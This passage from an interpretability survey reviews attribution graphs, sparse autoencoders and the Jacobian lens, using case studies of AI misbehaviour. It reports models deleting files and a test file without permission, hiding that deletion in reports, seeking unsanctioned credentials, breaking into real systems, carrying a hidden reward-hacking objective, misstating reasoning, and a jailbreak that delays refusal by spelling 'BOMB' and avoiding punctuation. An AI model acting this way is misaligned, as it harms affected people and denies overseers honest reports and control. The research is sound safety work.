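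### Written reasoning and actual computation

Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its graph. In three other cases, Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs with the reasoning the model wrote out before answering.

When Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it taking the square root of 64, which matched its written explanation. For cos(23423), which Haiku cannot compute directly, its explanation described using a calculator that it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the answer was probably a guess, although the graph might have been incomplete.

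In the third case, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which, according to the graph, it got by dividing the user's answer by 5. The number alone is weak evidence of this, because it is close to the true cosine, about 0.76. But suppressing the latents for "4", "5" and division moved the response away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. Misleading suggestions did not change its answer to the square-root problem.

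This evidence rules out Haiku's claim that it computed the cosine first. The evidence does not explain why Haiku used the user's answer, because attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed.

### A refusal that came late

Researchers can cover a longer decision by making a graph for each important token. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to put together the first letters of a phrase, which spelled "BOMB", and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word, began to give instructions, and refused only in the next sentence.

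The graph showed separate groups of latents producing the letters of "BOMB", with nothing that combined them into the idea of a bomb. Haiku therefore does not seem to have recognized the dangerous word when it began to comply. Even after it had written the word, latents for making a bomb stayed inactive until it wrote "To make a bomb". When the researchers activated one of these latents earlier, on the word "BOMB", Haiku refused immediately. Activating latents for bombs in general did not have this effect.

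Latents for the start of a new sentence also contributed to the refusal. This suggested that Haiku would take longer to refuse if it could not end a sentence, and telling it to avoid punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective. The account is still incomplete, because a graph contains only active latents and cannot show why the refusal latents did not fire earlier, and because part of the mechanism seems to lie in attention.

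### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained a model to have a hidden objective and then asked teams of auditors to find it. The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. The researchers gave the model fictional documents about flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and not to mention them. The model also began to exploit other flaws described in the documents, which it had not been trained to exploit.

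Three of the four teams uncovered the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. The exercise therefore shows that sparse autoencoders can help in an audit, but not how much they contributed to this one.

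Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in this model, using a transcoder trained only on ordinary documents and the fictional ones. One latent fired almost exclusively on text about the flaws. But it also fired on all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers presented as conversations with an assistant, and on only one of them without the conversation format. The objective had apparently become attached to the role of assistant.

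For three of the model's odd habits, the researchers made a graph and then suppressed this latent and several related ones:

- After writing a poem, the model often added a second one about the first. Suppression reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.
- After listing law schools, it told users to call the emergency number in 42% of responses and to vote in 56%. These fell to 6% and 0%.
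- Asked for the best ingredient for soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppression changed this to "vegetables".

In the soup example, the graphs showed that the latents for the flaws contributed only weakly to "Chocolate". Most of the support came from ordinary recipe latents, probably because the researchers had trained the model directly to recommend chocolate. Someone who saw only the effect of suppression might have concluded that the hidden objective was the main cause.

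Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective, so their work does not show that graphs would have revealed it to an auditor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested another tool on a harder version of the problem. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents that could read these descriptions were better at investigating a model that had been misaligned on purpose than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without that model's training data.

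### Behaving well because it looks like a test

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2025, examines behaviour whose cause nobody had planted. In one test, Anthropic gave the model 100 scenarios that tempted it to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. The model never did, but over 80% of its responses included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. It might have behaved well because of its values, because it recognized the test, or both.

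The researchers first used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Latents for fake content and fiction were among those whose activity in such scenarios had increased most during training. The researchers then chose fourteen directions to suppress. Ten were directions of SAE latents, and the other four were contrast vectors, each made by subtracting the activation on one prompt from the activation on another. In one pair, for example, one prompt described an AI being tested and the other described an AI talking to a user.

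Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random SAE latents caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect. In one scenario, the model's normal response did not mention a test, yet suppressing a contrast vector made it delete incriminating files. Recognising a test may therefore affect the model's behaviour even when it doesn't mention the test.

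These experiments show that the directions can influence the model, but not how much they usually do. To investigate this, Anthropic examined 1,000 responses from the early version. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the latents was only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. So recognizing tests seems to be a small part of why the model behaves well.

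The mechanism also remains unknown. A representation of being tested could lead a model to hide its intentions, or it could just remind the model of its ethical principles. Anthropic left this question to future work with circuit-finding methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda credits the result to the contrast vectors, which need no dictionary. The SAE's distinctive contribution was identifying concepts that became more active during training.

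### Misbehaviour in real use

Anthropic also studied sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, for programming. In some, the model took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut off the transcripts just before these actions and had the model continue from there many times.

Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect. In unsteered sessions, the vectors for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions, and the vector for caution was less active. Together, these results are stronger evidence than steering alone, because they connect the proposed causes to the model's natural behaviour. But they explain a tendency across many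 sessions, and would not explain why the model deleted a particular file.

Another session shows why a latent that is active during a behavior may not be its cause. The model searched a running program's memory for login credentials that it had not been given, and a latent for unsafe code fired during the search. When the researchers strengthened this latent, the model tended to stop and refuse. Anthropic describes a similar finding in its later report on Claude Mythos 5, where its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive. If representing a transgression can restrain a model, this awareness does not explain why the model takes those actions.

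In another case, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify the tests, and did not mention this in its report. Natural-language descriptions of its activations mentioned a concern about being penalized, although its written reasoning never mentioned grading. The SAE showed latents for rule-breaking but none for grading, and Anthropic suspects that the dictionary was too small to contain one. The descriptions can include invented details, and the researchers did not test whether the concern affected the model's behavior.

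Incidents in outside testing raise similar questions. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute did not yet know when the model had understood its actions were real.

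An explanation has to settle whether the model believed that everything was fictional, because if it did, the incident reveals less about what it would do to people it knew were real. One test is to replay the scenario and tell the model that the target is a real, unrelated person. If the model attacked just as often, that would be evidence against the fiction explanation, unless the model disbelieved what it was told. Measuring and suppressing latents for fictional content, as in the study of Sonnet 4.5, could help separate the two possibilities.

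Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These terms describe behaviour, and several internal mechanisms could produce either one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or a better ability to recognize tests.

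### Long decisions and missing graphs

The longer the decision, the less its explanation has relied on attribution graphs:

| Behaviour | Length of what researchers explained | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers under harm pressure | One token | Interactions between latents in attention heads, and steering |
| Working backwards from a user's answer | One number | A graph, steering, and changes to the user's answer |
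| Planned rhyme | One line | Graphs for two words, and steering |
| Late refusal | A few sentences | Graphs for several tokens, and steering |
| Hidden objective | One word, or the start of an added passage | Graphs, and suppression of a few latents |
| Recognizing tests (Sonnet 4.5) | A whole response | SAE latents and contrast vectors, with steering |
| Destructive actions (Mythos Preview) | The next actions in a long session | Emotion and personality vectors, with steering |

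A graph starts from the score of one token, but a model can word the same decision, such as refusing a request or deleting a file, in many different ways. Steering avoids this problem because researchers can change a direction throughout a response and judge the result as a whole, but they learn little about the steps between the direction and the behaviour.

Toy models played almost no part in these studies, none of which checked its explanation on a small network with a known answer. The closest connection is the work on harm pressure, which splits attention scores into pairs of interacting parts, much as earlier researchers did to explain induction heads in two-layer transformers.

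Hanna and Ameisen suggest applying graphs to longer decisions by starting from a direction in activation space that represents an action, such as refusing, instead of from a token. The graph would then show what contributed to the refusal, however the model worded it. Researchers would first have to find a direction that causes the action, perhaps with a probe or a contrast vector.

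## Does the combination scale, and do simpler tools do as well?

The most detailed explanations so far each cover a single prompt that researchers analysed by hand. To explain what large models do in general, the methods would have to work on larger models, longer computations and most kinds of prompt, with much less human work for each explanation. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others.

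### The costs of scaling up

Larger models need larger dictionaries, mainly because of rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents, roughly 80 times as many as their largest one had. In 2024 Anthropic said that finding every feature of Claude 3 Sonnet with its methods at the time would take far more computing power than it took to train the model.

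Cross-layer transcoders are more expensive still, because each latent has a separate direction for every layer it writes to. If a model has *L* layers and a residual stream of *d* dimensions, and the transcoder has *F* latents per layer, the number of weights is about

*Fd*(*L* + *L*(*L* + 1)/2)

The first term in the brackets counts the directions that latents read, and the second counts the directions they write. Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small has 49,152 latents in each of 12 layers, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the transcoder has about 3.4 billion weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. With four times as many layers and everything else unchanged, the transcoder would need nearly 14 times as many weights.

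The combination also requires a lot of data. Storing as many activations from each of 60 layers as Goodfire collected from one layer of a large model would take about 2,000 terabytes, though researchers can store less by recomputing activations as needed.

A company with enough money could pay these costs, but the method itself scales poorly to long computations. The number of active latents grows with the length of the prompt, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of the length, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 400 times as many possible connections as one of 50. Each graph also explains only one output token, while an agent can write tens of thousands during a task. Researchers could describe units larger than tokens. In June 2026 Anthropic published preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs, which summarize a whole turn of a conversation.

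Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This share was their own judgement of one model, and it might be quite different for randomly chosen prompts. Even in the successful cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. If every graph takes three hours and one in four gives a satisfying explanation, each such explanation takes 12 hours of expert work on average.

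### Reading graphs automatically

Software can take over some of this work. Birardi and Paulo's procedure for the state-capital graphs sorted and labelled latents without human help. ADAG, a system that Aryaman Arora and others introduced in 2026, groups the parts of a graph by what activates them and what they affect. A language model then describes each group, and the system scores the descriptions by how well they predict the group's behaviour. ADAG recovered sensible circuits on tasks that people had already analysed. It also found groups in Llama 3.1 8B that helped a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) produce harmful advice. The researchers could use these groups to steer the model.

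In 2025 Anthropic gave an AI agent the more open-ended task of investigating the model with a hidden objective. The agent talked to the model, searched its training data, and examined SAE latents. It identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

Automation reduces the hours spent analyzing each graph, but it can't recover information that the graph lacks. If an error node or a fixed attention pattern hides the important step, automated analysis will miss it too.

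### Probes and prompts

Many practical tasks don't need a graph or a dictionary. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ordinary linear probes on this task with probes that could use only a few SAE latents. The team had expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that this prediction seems to have been largely false. The linear probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks, while the SAE probes did clearly worse. Training the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap.

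Subhash Kantamneni and others ran a similar comparison on 113 datasets, including conditions with few examples or wrong labels. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not improve the overall results.

We would expect this because a linear probe can use any direction in activation space, and training finds the one that best separates the labelled examples. A probe on latents can only combine what the dictionary already contains, and it cannot use the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

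SAEs also did badly on AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others released in January 2025 to test methods for detecting and steering concepts. AxBench measures detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random example with the concept higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, SAE latents averaged about 0.70, and a difference in means (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it) reached 0.94.

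For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one rating is low. SAEs averaged about 0.17, the difference in means 0.24, and asking for the concept in the prompt 0.89.

Part of this failure came from choosing the wrong latents. AxBench took its concepts from the latents' automatic labels. These labels describe the text that activates a latent, but the latent may have little effect on the output. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov selected latents by their effect on the output. Steering then worked two to three times as well, which made SAEs competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

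SAEs have also beaten simple baselines in a practical application. Goodfire and the Japanese company Rakuten needed to detect personal information in customers' messages but could train only on artificial ones. They reported that classifiers built on SAE latents transferred to real messages better than probes on raw activations. DeepMind's team had hoped for this advantage but did not find it, so it seems to depend on the task.

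### Finding what nobody was looking for

Kenny Peng and others argued in 2025 that most of the disappointing results come from using SAEs to act on known concepts, and that SAEs are better at discovering unknown ones. A probe can learn a known concept directly from labeled examples, but someone who doesn't know which concepts matter can't label examples of them.

HypotheSAEs, a method from the same group, uses an SAE for discovery. For example, to learn why some headlines get more clicks, researchers train an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines and select the latents that best predict clicks. A language model labels these latents, and the researchers test the labels as hypotheses on new headlines. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods. It also used 10 to 100 times less computing power than methods in which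 language models propose the hypotheses.

Researchers used an SAE comparison to find signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then did much of the steering with simpler contrast vectors. A dictionary with many bad latents can still be useful for this kind of discovery if researchers check what they find by another method. But it will miss concepts that it doesn't contain, and researchers may never notice.

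### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method of discovery that takes fewer resources and needs neither a dictionary nor labelled examples (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary.

An older method, the logit lens, treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer and converts it directly into scores for the next token. This often produces nonsense in earlier layers, which may represent the same concept in a different direction. The J-lens first estimates how directions in a middle layer correspond to directions in the last one:

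*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here *h* is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and *h*_final is the stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative is the Jacobian, a table of how *h*_final responds to small changes in *h*. The researchers average this table over token positions and a thousand prompts. *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final stream into a score for each token. Norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

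Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 units in one text and by 1 in another, and lowers it by 1 in a third. The average effect is 1, so the J-lens associates this direction with "spider". If a direction promoted the word in only one unusual text, its average effect would be close to zero. The J-lens therefore picks out concepts that the model could mention later in many contexts, even if it never mentions them in the text being examined.

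Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions. For example, strengths of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" would become 0.5 and 3, with the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

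Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions made the new answer the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model seems to use the animal to work out the answer, because swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers themselves, by about 17% of the model's depth. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the ant direction already contained some of the direction for "6".

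The swap resembles Lindsey and colleagues' replacement of Texas with California in Haiku 3.5, but it needs no transcoder or graph. It also takes far fewer resources to prepare. Nanda, in his part of the *External commentary* on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), reports that ten short prompts are enough for a usable lens. Making one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

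Gurnee and colleagues also built attribution graphs with J-lens directions as the nodes. Each direction corresponds to a word, so the nodes are already labeled. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the graph contained nodes for 21, 42 and 49 in the right order, and the "doubled" node contributed to the 42 node. But most of the influence on the output passed through unlabeled remainder nodes, so these graphs are much less complete than those built from dictionaries.

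### What the lens misses

The J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in an activation, and whether the rest matters depends on the task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the most active J-lens directions were suppressed, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

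Line breaking shows the limits most clearly, because the J-lens alone would have missed this computation, one of the best understood in a large model. Researchers had used SAE latents to find the curve on which Haiku 3.5 represents the number of characters in a line. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

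Even when the right words appear, the list doesn't show how they fit together. "Dog", "cat" and "chase" could mean that the dog chased the cat or that the cat chased the dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether J-lens directions carry information about who did what, and found that intervening on them did not change who the model assigned to each role. The researchers used positive controls to check that their method could detect such an effect. The J-lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words.

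Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing the results. Nanda and two students repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests with foreign languages and misspelt words worked, but those with poetry and multi-step arithmetic did not, possibly because the model was weaker or the experiments contained mistakes. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer was always at least as effective as swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, since the directions for pairs such as France and Paris may be closely related. *J-Lens*, which reports a failed replication on GPT-2, found the J-lens worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, even with five times as much data.

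A small model may do less of the reasoning that the J-lens is meant to reveal. *R-lens* (2026) offers some support for this, because its improved lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models but a growing advantage on larger ones. The R-lens changes how gradients pass back through the layers so that fewer errors accumulate. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. This suggests that some of the noise in early layers comes from the J-lens rather than the model.

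In October 2026 Anthropic described a further refinement, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor results. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the J-lens mathematically as a prediction of what the model will soon say. It concludes that the lens mostly reflects a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text, so it may be less suited to finding plans that the model will carry out much later.

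### Describing activations in sentences

Some researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences, which can express relationships that a list of words cannot. In December 2025, Anthropic described activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations. The natural-language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work without questions. They use two models, and training rewards the first for writing a description from which the second can rebuild the activation.

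This reward doesn't require every sentence to be true. A false detail doesn't lower the reward if the second model ignores it, and might raise it if both models have come to use the detail as a code. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, so the describing model may invent the thoughts that researchers want to monitor.

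Gurnee and colleagues compared these tools by giving AI agents six transcripts and 18 claims about what was happening inside Claude Opus 4.6. One agent could read J-lens words, another SAE latents, and another natural-language descriptions. The J-lens agent did slightly better than the SAE agent overall. It did about as well as the agent with descriptions on four of the six transcripts.

The J-lens agent did much worse on the other two transcripts. In one, Claude saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers and answered "42" when the user asked for an odd one. The J-lens showed words such as "reward" and "contestant", which were too vague to establish whether Claude suspected a test. The J-lens agent scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript, and the agent with descriptions scored 10. But the comparison favoured the descriptions, because the researchers had taken the correct answers from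 the earlier study of natural-language autoencoders.

Another comparison used the J-lens to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested without saying so. Natural-language descriptions had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. A simple score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" separated flagged positions from others with an AUC of 0.853. Such rare events are still hard to monitor. If the scores for flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches about 157 of the 198 flagged positions would also catch about 23,000 others.

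*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested several tools on a model that wrote a particular marker when it recognized a test, which let researchers check whether it had. With Anthropic's scoring, the J-lens had a median AUC of 0.53 across four sets of prompts, barely better than guessing. With a longer list of words, it reached 0.72, so the choice of words matters a great deal. On ordinary conversations, it reached 0.82, compared with 0.56 for an activation oracle, which is a more expressive tool.

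Nanda expects the J-lens to be about as useful as SAEs, mainly for suggesting hypotheses about strange behaviour. He is more doubtful about experiments in which the model misbehaves more after words such as "fake" are suppressed. The suppression might only stop the model from writing those words, and a model that can't write that a scenario is fake may be less likely to act on that idea.

### Two laboratories change direction

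Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that nearly complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already been useful. In one of their examples, steering revealed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and required only a rough idea of what a few directions represent.

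The team's experience with SAEs was another reason. In 2024 the researchers mostly measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. They could reduce the reconstruction error, but could not say what this allowed anyone to do. They learned more from tests such as detecting harmful prompts, and now recommend that every project have a proxy task, an objective test of progress towards the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also advises starting with prompting, steering, probes and the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex methods only when these fail.

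Although Anthropic's team had developed much of circuit tracing, it described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team replaced its long-term aim of fully understanding networks with work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted actions, while continuing basic research on how models reason and generalize.

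One reason Lindsey gives is that models have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The team also wants to predict how training will affect behaviour, because alignment training often generalizes poorly.

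The two laboratories have somewhat different reasons. DeepMind's team was disappointed with the results of its SAE work, while Lindsey mostly emphasizes new and urgent uses for interpretability. Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, goes further, saying that Nanda's most ambitious hopes for the field are probably dead.

### The case for full understanding

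Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the weight-sparse transformers, argues for continuing to pursue full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His first reason is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose a wrong assumption that nobody thought to test. His other reason is that future systems may be very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

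Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks measurable goals. Researchers can replace a network's activations with predictions from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance falls. He admits that all existing methods score zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, but he thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. He suggests aiming for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018.

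In a reply to the post, another researcher doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains so much detail about the world. Answering even one question about the model would also require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. Backup heads like those in the indirect-object circuit make this difficult in practice. The researcher also asks how the approach differs from pragmatic interpretability if it aims only to answer particular questions more reliably.

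Another reply defends Gao's position by arguing that if a company trains a model until a simple detector, such as a probe, stops finding deception, the model may learn to deceive in a way that the probe can't detect. If the company understood where the deception came from, it could correct the cause instead. This argument applies only if researchers reach that understanding in time, and the reply suggests that AI systems might do much of the research.

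*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two. It agrees that researchers should test their methods on real behaviour, but proposes training the interpreting system itself. In its example, the predictive concept decoder, one network compresses activations into a short list of concepts and another uses the list to answer questions about what the model will do. Training on such predictions gives the system an objective on which it can improve with more data and computing power, although a correct prediction can still rest on a correlation rather than the cause of the behaviour.
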